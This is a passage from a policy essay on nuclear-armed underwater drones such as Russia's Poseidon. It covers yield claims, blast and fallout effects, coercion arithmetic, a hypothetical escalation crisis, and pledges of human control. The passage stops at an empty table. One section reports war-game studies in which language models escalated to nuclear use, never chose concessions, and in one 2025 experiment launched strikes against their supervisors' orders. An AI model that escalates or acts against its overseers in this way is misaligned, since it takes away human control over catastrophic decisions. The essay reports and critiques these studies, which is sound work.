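Waves from a drone that exploded inside a harbor would not have to cross a shelf first, and they could be very destructive. According to the early American assessment in the ICAAD archive, waves from a Baker-sized bomb could seriously damage port facilities and warehouses. According to the handbook, some explosions flooded nearby beaches to twice the height of the approaching wave, which the scientists had not expected. Sidharth Kaushal, a naval specialist at the Royal United Services Institute in London, told Huet that Poseidon "could wipe out a coastal city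 but not the UK as a whole". David Hambling, a technology journalist, thought it would do less damage than a large nuclear explosion in the air above the same city.

The North Korean claim has the least evidence behind it. 38 North's *North Korea's New "Unmanned Underwater Nuclear Attack Craft"* (2023) quotes state media as promising a "super-scale radioactive tsunami" from Haeil. The drone's yield is unknown. North Korea's most powerful nuclear test, in 2017, was probably between 100 and 300 kilotons by most outside estimates, so the 1962 timeline for 100 kilotons is a reasonable guide if such a warhead fits in the drone. It describes a base surge nearly 3 kilometers from the explosion after two and a half minutes, and a 13-meter wave at 1.6 kilometers. That would be catastrophic for anyone on the waterfront at Busan, but the explosion would not produce a super-scale wave. 38 North judges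 that the drone adds little to North Korea's military capabilities.

### Where the yield figures come from

Russia has never published a yield for Poseidon, and in 2018 Putin spoke only of "massive nuclear ordnance". Published estimates of the yield differ by a factor of 50.

| Yield | Origin | How believable |
|---|---|---|
| 2 megatons | Repeated reports by the state news agency TASS; experts think it fits the vehicle's size | The most plausible, but unconfirmed |
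| 50 megatons | Press reading of the diagram shown on Russian television in 2015 | Doubtful; it would equal the largest bomb ever tested |
| 100 megatons | Simulated images in state-controlled media after the 2015 broadcast, repeated by Kiselyov in 2022 | Very unlikely; nobody has ever exploded such a weapon |

PISM traces the 100-megaton figure to Russian government-controlled media, which discussed the project soon after the supposed leak of 2015 and illustrated it with a warhead that could cause an artificial tsunami. Meta-Defense (2023), a French trade site, blames the Western press as well. According to the site, newspapers repeated the tsunami story until Russian propaganda adopted it and described a wave of several hundred meters.

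The same thing happened on a smaller scale in 2017. British tabloids reported that the commentator Viktor Baranets had written about setting off tsunamis with "mole" missiles buried off the American coast. Business Insider's *A physicist says blowing up nuclear weapons in the ocean* found that his article did not mention tsunamis or underwater explosions, and Baranets called the story a lie. Such reports help the Kremlin even when they are false, because they exaggerate the threat without any Russian official having to stand behind it.

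There are good reasons to doubt the high figures. The largest bomb ever exploded, the Soviet Tsar Bomba of 1961, yielded about 50 megatons and was more than 2 meters across, wider than the 1.8 meters reported for Poseidon's hull. Russia has not carried out a nuclear test explosion since Soviet times, so it would have to rely on an enormous untested warhead. Hambling called the 100-megaton claim "simply insane". Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, told Huet that Poseidon was a political weapon, almost made for that kind of television show.

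In 2025, Russian outlets and the tabloids were still switching between 2 and 100 megatons for Poseidon's yield, according to Army Recognition's *Russia claims successful launch of Poseidon nuclear submarine drone*. The conflicting figures suit a government that wants to frighten people without committing itself, because the smaller one makes the weapon sound real and the larger one makes it sound apocalyptic.

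Going from 2 to 100 megatons would multiply the distance at which a given blast pressure occurs by about 3.7, because that distance grows with the cube root of the yield. Waves at a given distance would be about seven times as high if their height grows with the square root of the yield. The amount of radioactive material could be up to 50 times greater if the two warheads produced their energy in the same way, but nobody outside Russia knows whether they would.

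The same secrecy surrounds a reported cobalt coating, which would make the contamination last longer. PISM found the idea in Russian coverage from 2015. Meta-Defense considers it discredited because most of the radioactive material would disperse in the ocean rather than on the coast. There is no evidence that Russia has built such a warhead.

### Why the damage is hard to forecast

Even if Russia published the yield, a forecaster would not know where the drone would explode. Small navigation errors over a long journey could leave it 10 kilometers from its target. A missile warhead that missed the center of a city by that distance would still destroy many buildings, but a drone that exploded that far from a harbor could leave it with something like the damage from a bad storm, plus an unknown amount of fallout, instead of ruining it.

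Water depth also changes the result. The 1958 American test Wahoo took place in much deeper water than Baker. It produced a base surge but no lasting radioactive cloud in the air, and the Navy found very little radioactivity on the surface of the sea. According to the handbook, up to 90% of the radioactive material can stay in the water after an underwater explosion. At Baker, some of it rose into a cloud with sediment from the lagoon floor. An estimate for a real harbor would have to account for its depth, its mud and the shape of its shore together.

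Currents carry the radioactive material that stays in the sea. *Modelling of dispersion of nuclear device explosion debris in the ocean* (New and Nurser, 2025) describes simulations that follow radioactive water for months after an explosion, using a reconstruction of ocean conditions over the past 50 years. The simulations are meant to show inspectors where to look for traces of a secret test. They need two versions, one in which the explosion doesn't touch the seabed and the radioactive material dissolves and spreads, and one in which the material sticks to sediment particles and slowly sinks as it drifts. A coastal government would want to know which case applied, because the second could leave contaminated mud on the bottom of a port for years.

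Where radioactive material lands once it reaches the air depends on wind and rain. *Comparative Assessment of the Potential Consequences of a Nuclear Device Detonation Event* (Pavelescu, Acasandrei and colleagues, 2026) models a nuclear attack on Snake Island, a Ukrainian island in the Black Sea about 40 kilometers from Romania. It compares a 50-kiloton explosion in the air with a 150-kiloton explosion on the ground. In the model, the blast and immediate radiation from the smaller explosion did not reach the Romanian mainland. Fallout from a ground explosion can travel hundreds of kilometers downwind, and in the study its path depended heavily on wind patterns and local rain.

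To see the worst case for the ground explosion, the study assumed a constant strong wind toward Bucharest and no rain, though real weather is rarely so steady. It also ran the scenarios through two computer programs, because programs can make different assumptions and calculate different radiation doses for the same explosion. Neither scenario was under water, where the escaping material is wetter and stays lower, so a model built for dry soil would need adjusting before it could be used for a harbor.

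Rain can leave a distant place more contaminated than a near one. After the Chernobyl reactor accident in 1986, rain washed enough radioactive cesium onto the hills of north Wales, more than 2,000 kilometers away, that the British government restricted the sale of sheep from some farms until 2012. A reactor fire and a nuclear explosion release different mixtures of material, but rain affects where the fallout lands in both cases.

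The number of deaths would also depend on whether people had left. A slow drone gives a city more time than a missile does, if someone knows it is coming. If North Korea announced that a Haeil was on its way to Busan, South Korea might have up to three days to move more than three million people, and it has never tried an evacuation like that. In 2005 more than two million people fled the Texas coast ahead of Hurricane Rita, and about 100 died in the evacuation, many in traffic or from the heat. A government would also have to guess which port to empty, and if it guessed wrong, it might send people into the path of the fallout.

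Spriggs said in the Business Insider article that a 10-megaton weapon dropped on a city could kill millions, whereas a small tsunami from the same weapon might kill a few thousand people near the beach. The tsunami figure counts only deaths from the wave. Fallout, the part of the damage that nobody can forecast well, could raise it a great deal.

### Contamination across borders

Fallout and currents also carry the damage to countries outside the conflict. Hambling told Huet that an attack on Britain would probably affect France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Scandinavia. Ireland, which is not in NATO, is closer to Faslane than any of them. Even if no fallout landed on Irish soil, Irish fishermen could lose their livelihoods because customers would be afraid to buy their fish.

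The contamination might also reach the attacker's own country. The wind over Estonia blows most often from the southwest, and St. Petersburg, with more than five million people, lies about 320 kilometers east of Tallinn. A drone that Russia exploded off Tallinn could therefore contaminate Russia's second city. Off Busan, summer winds tend to blow from the south, toward North Korea, and winter winds from the northwest, toward Japan. A branch of the warm current that passes Busan also flows north along the Korean coast. Kim Jong Un could attack in winter to reduce the risk to North Korea, but the wind that day might still blow north.

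Russia would risk less contamination at home if it attacked the United States, since the Atlantic or the Pacific lies between them. But by then it would be in a full nuclear war, in which a little extra fallout would hardly influence anyone's decisions. The risk of contaminating its own territory is most likely to restrain an attacker in the regional disputes where blackmail with a drone would otherwise be most tempting.

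### What unpredictability does to a threat

Uncertainty about the damage can help a coercer, because people tend to imagine the worst. In the earlier example, the island was worth 10 and the harbor 200, so the neighbor should give in if complying lowered the chance of a strike by more than 5 percentage points. If its leaders also fear that the drone would make the city behind the harbor uninhabitable, and put the total loss at 800, the threshold falls to 10/800, or 1.25 points. By letting people believe the rumors, the nuclear state has cut the threshold to a quarter of what it was without changing the drone.

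Uncertainty about fallout, however, makes the threat less credible. A nuclear state that can't predict the fallout can't be sure it won't poison its own cities or enrage a neutral country whose trade it needs. The neighbor and its ally can look at the same wind maps and conclude that the state is less likely to attack. If uncertainty doubles the loss *L* but halves *p* − *q*, the extra risk from defiance, the coercer gains nothing from it.

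A drone that attacks unless its owner calls it off avoids part of this problem, because the owner's second thoughts no longer protect the target. But a larger *L* also makes accidents more frightening, and that fear helps the coercer only if complying gets the drone out of the target's waters quickly.

The coercer also can no longer credibly promise to limit the harm. Schelling thought that the power to hurt is most useful when the coercer holds some of it back, so that the victim still has something to lose and a reason to settle. Suppose a state threatens to destroy one naval base, and nothing else, unless its neighbor withdraws a garrison from an island. The neighbor might believe the promise of restraint if the weapon were a conventional missile. If it were a nuclear drone, the neighbor would have to allow for a contaminated city, a closed port and fallout over farmland, because a change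 in the wind could spread the contamination beyond the base, whatever the state intended.

For the same reason, a nuclear drone would be a poor choice for a warning shot. A government that wanted to show resolve without killing many people could explode a warhead high over empty sea, where little fallout would come down nearby. An underwater explosion off a coast would create a base surge, contaminate fish and possibly produce a radioactive cloud, and the government could not tell its neighbors beforehand who would be affected.

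Exaggerating Poseidon's power can also weaken the threat. Voters may believe in a 500-meter wave, but a defense ministry's scientists can compare that height with the depth of the sea and tell the cabinet that the wave is impossible. Ministers may then doubt Moscow's other claims about Poseidon, including the true ones. A threat that accurately described the contamination at Bikini would be harder to dismiss. Britain's scientists could not tell ministers how much of Glasgow would be habitable a year after an explosion at Faslane, because the answer would depend on the warhead, the mud in the loch and the weather in the week of the explosion.

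## How a crisis over a launched nuclear drone could escalate

A government facing a nuclear drone would have to act before its scientists could say how much damage to expect. Suppose that the nuclear state in the earlier example has landed troops on its neighbor's island, and that the neighbor's ally is preparing a fleet to help drive them out. At noon on Monday the nuclear state announces that a nuclear-armed drone has been at sea since midnight. It threatens to destroy the ally's main naval base unless the ally publicly promises to stay out of the war, and says it will call the drone back if the ally does so.

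The countries and timetable are imaginary, but the drone has the speed and range that Russia claims for Poseidon. The threat resembles the one against American submarine bases that William Alberque described.

### How much time the ally would have

A source in the Russian arms industry told TASS that Poseidon can travel at up to 70 knots, or about 130 kilometers per hour, according to The Moscow Times' *Putin Defies Trump With Second Nuclear Weapons Test in Days* (2025). At that speed it would cover 10,000 kilometers in 77 hours, and at 110 kilometers per hour it would take 91 hours. A drone launched at 12 a.m. on Monday would arrive between about 5 a.m. and 7 p.m. on Thursday.

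| Weapon and starting point | Distance to target | Travel time |
|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missile from another continent | 10,000 km | About 30 minutes |
| Burevestnik cruise missile at 930 km/h | 10,000 km | About 11 hours |
| Poseidon from the far side of an ocean | 10,000 km | 77–91 hours |
| Poseidon from a submarine closer in | 1,000 km | 8–9 hours |
| Poseidon already waiting off the coast | 100 km | 46–55 minutes |

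Critics of new nuclear weapons often say they give leaders less time to decide. SIPRI makes this point about neighbors such as India and Pakistan, where short flight times add to the pressure to retaliate at once. The concern applies to a Poseidon already waiting offshore, but not to one still crossing an ocean. The target of a missile knows when the missile's half-hour flight begins, but a waiting drone might start its final run unnoticed.

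The ally can't tell which row of the table applies. The nuclear state says the drone left at midnight, but it could have left a week earlier and already be lying outside the harbor, or it could still be aboard its submarine.

Even if the announcement is true, the days before Thursday are useful only if the drone can still receive an order to turn back. Suppose it rises to listen for one every 12 hours, and its last chance before arriving is at midnight on Wednesday. The real deadline is then several hours before the drone arrives. If it has a 10% chance of missing the order each time it listens, an order sent on Wednesday evening has a 10% chance of failing. An order sent on Monday evening would have five chances to get through, and would almost certainly succeed unless the receiver was broken. If the ally is going to give in, it would do better to do so early, even though it knows less on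 Monday than it will later.

The ally also has to believe that a recall would work. Let *a* be the chance that the nuclear state would let the attack go ahead if the ally defied it, and *r* the chance that an order to stop would reach the drone. If the drone attacks unless it receives that order, the chance of a strike is 1 − *r* when the ally gives in and 1 − (1 − *a*) × *r* when it does not. By giving in, the ally lowers the chance of a strike by the difference:

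*a* × *r*

With the earlier values of 200 for the harbor and 10 for the promise to the neighbor, and with *a* at 8%, the ally should give in only if it thinks *r* is above 62.5%. An ally that thinks *r* is 50% would expect a 50% chance of a strike if it gives in and a 54% chance if it doesn't. It would be in terrible danger but have little reason to do what the nuclear state wants, and a much better reason to look for the drone and sink it.

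The nuclear state could make its promise more believable by recalling a second drone while the ally's navy watched. That would reveal how the drone sounds and how it receives orders, so an admiral might well refuse.

### Alerts and evacuation

On Monday afternoon the ally would probably put its nuclear forces on alert and send its submarines to sea. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) provides the best evidence. It reports a war game in which 580 players formed 115 teams, each acting as the cabinet of a nuclear state in a dispute with an equally strong neighbor. In the first scenario, the neighbor stirred up an uprising in a border region and took it over, and 33% of teams went on nuclear alert. In the second, the neighbor invaded and was considering using nuclear weapons first, and 81% went on alert.

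Many of these teams meant the alert to be defensive. One wrote that it would alert its forces to make them harder to destroy, with no plan to use them. But an opponent watching missile submarines leave harbor can't know that. The nuclear state in the drone crisis might conclude that the ally was preparing to attack and alert its own forces. The ally would then take that alert as proof that the threat was serious.

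The nuclear state could also interpret an evacuation around the base in two ways. It could see panic, and might then add to its demands, or it could see a government clearing its cities before a war. Evacuation would also reduce what the ally gains by giving in. If it cut the loss from a strike from 200 to 100, giving in would save at most 8, less than the promise is worth, even if the recall were certain to work. A successful evacuation would therefore weaken the threat, and the nuclear state might want to act before the ally completed it.

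Meanwhile the neighbor is still fighting for its island. If the ally says nothing for a day while its cabinet argues, the neighbor's leaders may decide that it has abandoned them and ask for surrender terms. The war could be lost before the ally decides whether to join. The nuclear state would probably credit its drone, though the neighbor surrendered because it mistook the cabinet's disagreement for abandonment.

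### The search

By Monday noon, a drone traveling at 130 kilometers per hour could be anywhere within 1,560 kilometers of its starting point. In open ocean, that is an area of about 7.6 million square kilometers, nearly the size of Australia, and by midnight it would be four times as large. The ally would do better to guard the approaches to its base than to search the ocean, because the drone must eventually go there and should be loud if it is moving at full speed.

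The ally would still want aircraft and submarines further out, the same forces it would use to hunt the nuclear state's missile submarines. The nuclear state might therefore mistake a search for one drone for an attempt to destroy its second-strike force. SIPRI calls escalation inadvertent when a state does not expect its action to escalate a conflict, usually because it has unknowingly crossed a line that matters to its rival. The ally could reduce this danger by announcing where it was searching and avoiding the waters where missile submarines usually patrol, if it knew where those were. But the drone's owner would then also know which route to avoid.

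Searchers also make mistakes. In the 1982 Falklands War, British forces used many torpedoes and depth charges against suspected submarines but did not hit the Argentine submarine San Luis, which was patrolling nearby. A tired crew with orders to sink a drone on sight could mistakenly sink a submarine with a hundred people aboard.

Software could sort thousands of sonar contacts faster than people can. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, thinks that AI in warning and surveillance could give leaders more time, which would help in this kind of crisis. But the lack of training data would be a problem, since a sonar classifier would be trained on many recordings of whales and freighters and possibly none of a Poseidon.

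### Sinking a weapon with no crew

Suppose the ally finds the drone while it is still a thousand kilometers away. The ally would see sinking it as self-defense. The nuclear state might see the sinking as an attack on its nuclear forces, or only as the loss of a machine.

Past shootdowns suggest that a state would react more mildly to losing a drone than to losing a crewed aircraft. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. In 2019 Iran shot down an American drone worth $130 million. President Trump pointed out that nobody had been aboard, and the United States responded with a cyberattack.

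In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) tested whether people respond less forcefully to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft. Seven teams, made up of 28 people with military experience, had 30 minutes to respond after a fictional country shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft. The four teams that heard it was a drone proposed no military strikes. The three that heard its crew of four had died all proposed strikes. If three of the seven teams would have wanted strikes whether or not the aircraft had a crew, the probability that chance would assign all three to the crewed version is 1 in 35. The players who lost a drone joked about it, and one team agreed that it would not go to war over a Predator. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American officers, who on average chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when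 the pilot survived.

The comparison with a nuclear drone is limited because the Predator in the game was unarmed and cost about $4 million, and the players considered it disposable. A Poseidon carries a nuclear warhead and a reactor, and Russia may have only a handful. Russia's published nuclear doctrine, revised in November 2024, lists attacks on military facilities that would disrupt its nuclear response among the conditions for possible nuclear use. It is unclear whether an attack on a drone heading for an enemy harbor would meet that condition. The game also tested only American players, and no civilian leader had to explain the loss to the public.

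Because the drone has no crew, a government that wants a way out of the crisis could say nothing about its loss or claim that it had broken down. Lin-Greenberg's later book describes drones as adding "new rungs on the escalation ladder", according to MIT's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*. A nuclear state that loses a drone can also send another, which it could not do so lightly with a crewed submarine. Lin-Greenberg warns that restraint may not last through repeated losses, and that leaders who expect little retaliation may be quicker to shoot. The ally might therefore sink the drone too readily because it expects the nuclear state to do little in response.

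### Breaking the drone's link

If the ally cannot find the drone, it might try to hack the system that sends the drone's orders, or jam or bomb the transmitter. Breaking the link could save the harbor if the drone is waiting for an order to attack, but it guarantees the attack if the drone is set to strike unless ordered to stop. The ally may not know how the drone is set.

Schneider and colleagues' war game mainly tested what teams do when they think they have a way into an enemy's nuclear command system. The researchers gave some teams a cyber exploit for breaking into that system and told them it would very likely stop the enemy from launching, though nobody knew for how long. They told other teams that the enemy had such an exploit against them. A third group had both the exploit and the vulnerability, and a fourth had neither.

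No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, 21% of the teams with only an exploit used them, as did 11% of the teams with both an exploit and a vulnerability. No team without an exploit did. The vulnerable teams were mostly more cautious, partly because they doubted that their weapons would work, although they had been expected to strike for fear of losing control of them. Confidence in an exploit proved more dangerous than that fear. In the second scenario, 82% of the exploit-only teams used their exploit, often together with plans to destroy the enemy's nuclear forces by conventional means. More than 30% of the teams without an exploit included one in their plans anyway.

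These percentages come from few teams. About 95 teams played the second scenario and 9% of them used nuclear weapons, which is eight or nine teams, so two or three deciding differently would have changed the result considerably. Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the exploit more powerful than a real one would probably be. The game had no opposing team to respond and no allies, and about 71% of the players were American. The results show that people with an apparent advantage can talk themselves into using it, but not how likely a real cabinet would be to do so.

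An ally that thinks it can hack the drone would have an advantage of this kind, and a nuclear state that suspected this could make matters worse by how it responded. Some of the vulnerable teams in the game handed launch authority to junior commanders or turned to automation. One planned to "emphasize dead hand orders" to its nuclear forces. The equivalent for a drone would be an order to ignore all further commands. That would protect it from false orders, but the state could no longer keep its promise to recall it.

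Schneider (2026) argues that a command network that depends on a few central points is efficient but gives an enemy a reason to strike them first. Few transmitters can reach a submerged drone, and the same ones may carry orders to missile submarines. If the ally bombed one to stop the drone, the nuclear state might think the ally was trying to prevent it from retaliating.

### What the drone is carrying

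The ally's only evidence that the warhead is nuclear is the nuclear state's claim. The drone, like a dual-capable cruise missile, might carry a conventional warhead instead. It might also carry a dummy, which would frighten people as much as a real nuclear warhead until someone recovered it.

Detecting radiation wouldn't show whether the drone carried a nuclear warhead. A few meters of seawater absorb most of a warhead's radiation, so a ship or aircraft would detect nothing. A vehicle that got close enough would detect Poseidon's reactor, which is radioactive whatever the drone is carrying. The ally would have to assume the drone was nuclear-armed, so a nuclear state that sent a conventional drone against a warship might provoke the response to a nuclear attack.

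The ally could also mistake a non-nuclear vehicle for a nuclear drone. Navies and scientists use many uncrewed underwater vehicles, and after Monday's announcement any of them near the ally's coast would look like a possible bomb. The ally could sink a Chinese survey vehicle and bring a third country into the crisis.

### The submarine that launched it

If the submarine carries six drones, as Belgorod may, it has five left after launching one. On Monday the ally would know that sinking it could prevent five more launches. The nuclear state would know this too, and the submarine's captain might want to launch the rest before losing them. Each side would therefore have a reason to act before the other. Even though the drone takes three days to arrive, both sides would still have to decide quickly what to do about the submarine.

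The temptation to attack the submarines would be even greater before the crisis, when all the drones are aboard. Destroying Russia's two Poseidon submarines at the pier would be much easier than finding a drone in the ocean. But an attack would kill sailors, probably on Russian territory, to prevent a threat that Moscow might never make. In Lin-Greenberg's game, the deaths of four crew members led all three teams to want strikes.

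The ally's attack submarines could instead follow the carrier from port, as navies already do with each other's submarines, and wait to see whether it launched anything. The captain of the trailing boat would then have to judge from the sound of a tube opening whether the carrier was starting a nuclear attack, running a test or releasing a minisubmarine to inspect a cable.

### Wednesday's decision

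If nobody has found the drone by Wednesday, the ally could promise to stay out of the war, or it could treat the threat as a bluff and let its fleet sail.

A promise may be harder to make if the fleet has already left, because ships, like the drone, need days to return. If the fleet stops halfway, the ally's ministers may think they have given in, while the nuclear state may think they are waiting for the drone to turn back before they continue. Neither side can easily prove that it has stopped, and although a neutral country could watch the fleet turn round, nobody could watch the drone do so.

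If the ally lets the fleet sail, it is betting that the nuclear state will order the drone to stop anyway. The nuclear state may put off that order for another hour because it thinks the ally is about to give in. They could cause a nuclear explosion even if both are trying to avoid one.

Some advisers might by then have asked a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, about the problem. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three such models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of the games without a deadline and in all of the games with one. Both sides made nuclear threats in 95% of the games, and the threatened side more often escalated than conceded. The models never chose any of the eight options for giving ground, which ranged from a minimal concession to surrender.

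Payne's game also had random accidents that replaced a player's move with a more violent one, and only that player knew it was an accident. If a drone missed an order to stop, the government that launched it would likewise know this was an accident, and the other government would not. Such accidents twice took GPT-5.2 to all-out nuclear war, after it had already chosen extreme moves. Gemini 3 Flash was the only model that chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once.

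The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate their effect from that of the scenarios' other details. Twenty-one games is also a small sample, and losing has no consequences for a model outside the game. In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the Royal United Services Institute, Leo Keay argues that such abstract games reveal little about real crises. He ran his own simulations, including one of a war over Taiwan in 2030, and gave the model military doctrine and historical cases to draw on. Nuclear first use tended to come when one side was about to lose the regional war, and it often stayed limited. His article gives no rates, so his results are hard to compare with Payne's.

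The results of the largest test are less alarming. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, to eight models and asked every question five times. Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers about escalation, and recommended a nuclear threat in 8% to 22%, depending on the model. All five of a model's answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, so a minister who asked the same question twice might get different advice.

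The model's advice also varied by country, with nuclear threats or use recommended 31% of the time on average for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues note that this need not be bias, because countries have different strategies. Their questions were multiple choice and left out conditional offers, private messages and talks with allies, the options a government would most need in the drone crisis. The study also had no human answers for comparison.

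Earlier studies were more alarming. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarizes a 2025 experiment in which 12 models sometimes launched nuclear strikes against their supervisors' orders. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) recounts war games in which five models all tended to escalate suddenly and unpredictably. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a game in which only one of two countries has nuclear weapons and can win by launching in the last round, with no risk of retaliation. Jensen and colleagues report that some of the models recommended a strike far less often when asked the same question in Japanese instead of English.

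None of these experiments included a nuclear drone. A language model's choices in a game are poor evidence of what a president would do, but better evidence of the advice a president might receive. An adviser who used a model to list the options on Wednesday should expect it to suggest threats more readily than concessions, and ask it the same question several times.

### An explosion at sea

If something exploded on Thursday morning, 60 kilometers from the naval base, the sound would reach listening stations 5,000 kilometers away within an hour, since it travels about 1.5 kilometers per second in seawater. Analysts could work out from the recordings where the explosion happened and roughly how large it was, but not who had caused it or why.

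The nuclear state may have ordered the attack, and the drone may have missed. The order to stop may have failed, or the warhead may have gone off by itself. The nuclear state might not know which of these happened, because the drone could not report back. If its leaders called it an accident, they might be telling the truth, but the ally would have little reason to believe them after a threat whose deadline fell on the same day.

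Investigators could compare radioactive debris with what they know of each country's warheads, but this would take days or weeks, and the sea would have diluted much of the evidence. The ally's leaders would come under pressure to retaliate long before then. They could wait if their own weapons were safe at sea, but waiting would be harder if they thought five more drones were on the way.

An unannounced explosion would be even more confusing. With so few suspects, the victim would probably blame Russia or North Korea, whichever it had worse relations with, and a third country with a grudge could exploit that. Both governments therefore have good reason to know, and be able to prove, where their drones are.

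### The tests of October 2025

No government has yet announced that a nuclear-armed drone is on its way, but Russia's tests in 2025 showed how quickly an announcement can set off a reaction. A smaller episode had preceded the tests. On August 1, Trump said he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move closer to Russia after Dmitry Medvedev taunted him online with a reference to the Dead Hand. Moscow played the matter down.

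After Russia announced the Burevestnik flight on October 26, Trump said the test was not "appropriate" and that Putin should end the war in Ukraine "instead of testing missiles", The Moscow Times reports. He added that the United States had a nuclear submarine off Russia's coast, so it did not need a missile that could fly 8,000 miles.

Within a day of Putin's Poseidon announcement on October 29, Trump ordered the start of American nuclear weapons testing, shortly before he met Chinese leader Xi Jinping in Busan. He didn't name Poseidon or Burevestnik, and he may have been thinking as much of China as of Russia.

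A nuclear test usually means a nuclear explosion, and Russia had only tested a drone and a missile. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said that neither was a nuclear test, and that Russia would respond if anyone else broke the moratorium on nuclear explosions. On November 2, US Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the planned US tests would not involve nuclear explosions. In an interview broadcast the same day, Trump said that Russia and China were testing in secret and that the United States would test as well.

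On November 5 Putin told his officials to draft proposals on possible preparations for nuclear tests. His defense minister, Andrei Belousov, had recommended immediately readying the old Soviet test site on Novaya Zemlya. Within a week, the crisis had gone from a drone that, as far as anyone knows, carried no live warhead to two nuclear powers discussing nuclear explosions, which neither had carried out for more than 30 years. Uncertainty about what Trump meant by testing was part of the problem.

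This crisis was far milder than the one over the island. Nobody had set a deadline, and both governments had weeks to explain themselves. The argument over testing has continued. In February 2026 a senior State Department official accused China of secretly carrying out a nuclear explosion in 2020, which China denied. Neither the United States nor Russia is known to have exploded a nuclear weapon since Trump's order.

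## Whether pledges of human control and arms treaties cover nuclear drones

Several governments have promised to keep nuclear weapons under "human control," but none is known to have explained whether that covers a drone that a crew launches and then leaves to travel alone for days. This ambiguity could lead to a dispute like the one between Washington and Moscow over nuclear testing, which arose partly because they defined "testing" differently. Arms treaties are more precise, but their drafters did not have such drones in mind.

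### What governments have promised

The broadest pledge is in the Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a formal statement of nuclear policy. The administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Britain and France adopted very similar wording that year in a joint paper with the United States. The Trump administration did not publish its own review in 2025, which Saalman thinks makes it harder to tell whether American policy is changing.

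On November 16, 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons", but did not mention the steps that lead up to the decision or follow from it. China's arms control white paper of November 2025 is vaguer, calling for human control over "relevant weapon systems" without saying that these include nuclear ones. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI, where they could clarify what they meant in 2024 if both are willing to discuss nuclear weapons.

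Russia and North Korea, the two governments that say they are building nuclear drones, have promised the least about human control. Russia has made no comparable public pledge. Its nuclear doctrine says that the president decides on nuclear use, but doesn't say what a machine may do after he has decided. North Korea's 2022 law on nuclear forces gives Kim Jong Un sole command and says that a strike will follow "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command system. That may only mean that officers would carry out a prepared plan, but the law doesn't rule out a computer launching the strike.

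Even governments that have promised human control may not mean the same thing by it. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, found broad agreement that humans should keep control of nuclear decisions, but no clear definition of which actions this covers. Some governments may mean that a person approves each step, and others that a person supervises and can step in.

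### The United Nations texts

On December 1, 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command systems, the networks that warn leaders of an attack and carry their orders. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, and no nuclear-armed state voted for it. *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) demands human control and oversight of these systems and urges nuclear-armed states to declare that systems using AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The resolution is not legally binding.

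The resolution's preamble quotes the American, Chinese, French and British pledges, yet the United States, France and Britain voted against it. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, report that the three objected because the text left out the possible benefits of AI in command systems. Russia also voted against it, arguing that the nuclear-armed states should first discuss the matter among themselves. Pakistan abstained, partly because it thought the resolution ignored differences in how states run their command systems and how much they disclose about them.

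For nuclear drones, the resolution's more important limitation is that it covers only command systems. A government could comply fully and still send out a Poseidon, because the drone is a weapon that receives the command system's orders. Someone could argue that the drone's receiver, and the software that checks whether an order is genuine, belong to that system. Russia would be unlikely to accept this, and the resolution does not settle the point.

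Another set of UN talks concerns autonomous weapons, usually defined as weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports the latest General Assembly vote on them. A Poseidon that searched for an aircraft carrier would probably meet this definition, but one sent to a harbor's coordinates would not, because a person chose the target.

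The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons bans nuclear weapons of every kind, so these questions don't arise under it. But no nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty, and all nine boycotted its first review conference. The Los Angeles Times article *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations* (2026) reports that on December 4, 2026, the treaty's 75 members called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control.

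### Does a human launch amount to human control?

The Russian drone complies with pledges of human control if nuclear use begins at launch. The Russian president would give the order, another official would confirm it and sailors would fire the drone. Nobody can steer a ballistic missile once its engines have burned out, and no government says that such missiles violate the pledges. By this reading, the drone's three-day journey differs from a missile's flight only in taking much longer.

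But nuclear use can also mean the explosion. A missile explodes about half an hour after launch, which gives a leader too little time to learn much. During a drone's 77-hour journey, the two sides might agree to a ceasefire, or the leader who ordered the launch might lose power. If nobody can then cancel the attack, the drone will carry out a decision made in circumstances that no longer exist. Pugwash's *Rome workshop on AI and Nuclear Weapons* proposes a demanding test of meaningful control, in which people must keep both the authority and the time to reject an AI system's recommendations. The workshop was discussing advice to leaders, not vehicles, but a drone that cannot receive an order would fail any similar test.

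The American, British and French wording supports this stricter reading better than the Biden–Xi statement does, because it also covers "executing" a decision. Taken literally, though, that wording would forbid the guidance computer in every missile. A more sensible test is whether the machine decides something that no person has decided. The table applies this test to five sets of instructions a nuclear drone might have. The answers are interpretations, since no government has given its own.

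| The drone's instructions | Human control of "the decision to use" (United States and China) | Human control of "informing and executing" decisions (United States, Britain and France) |
|---|---|---|
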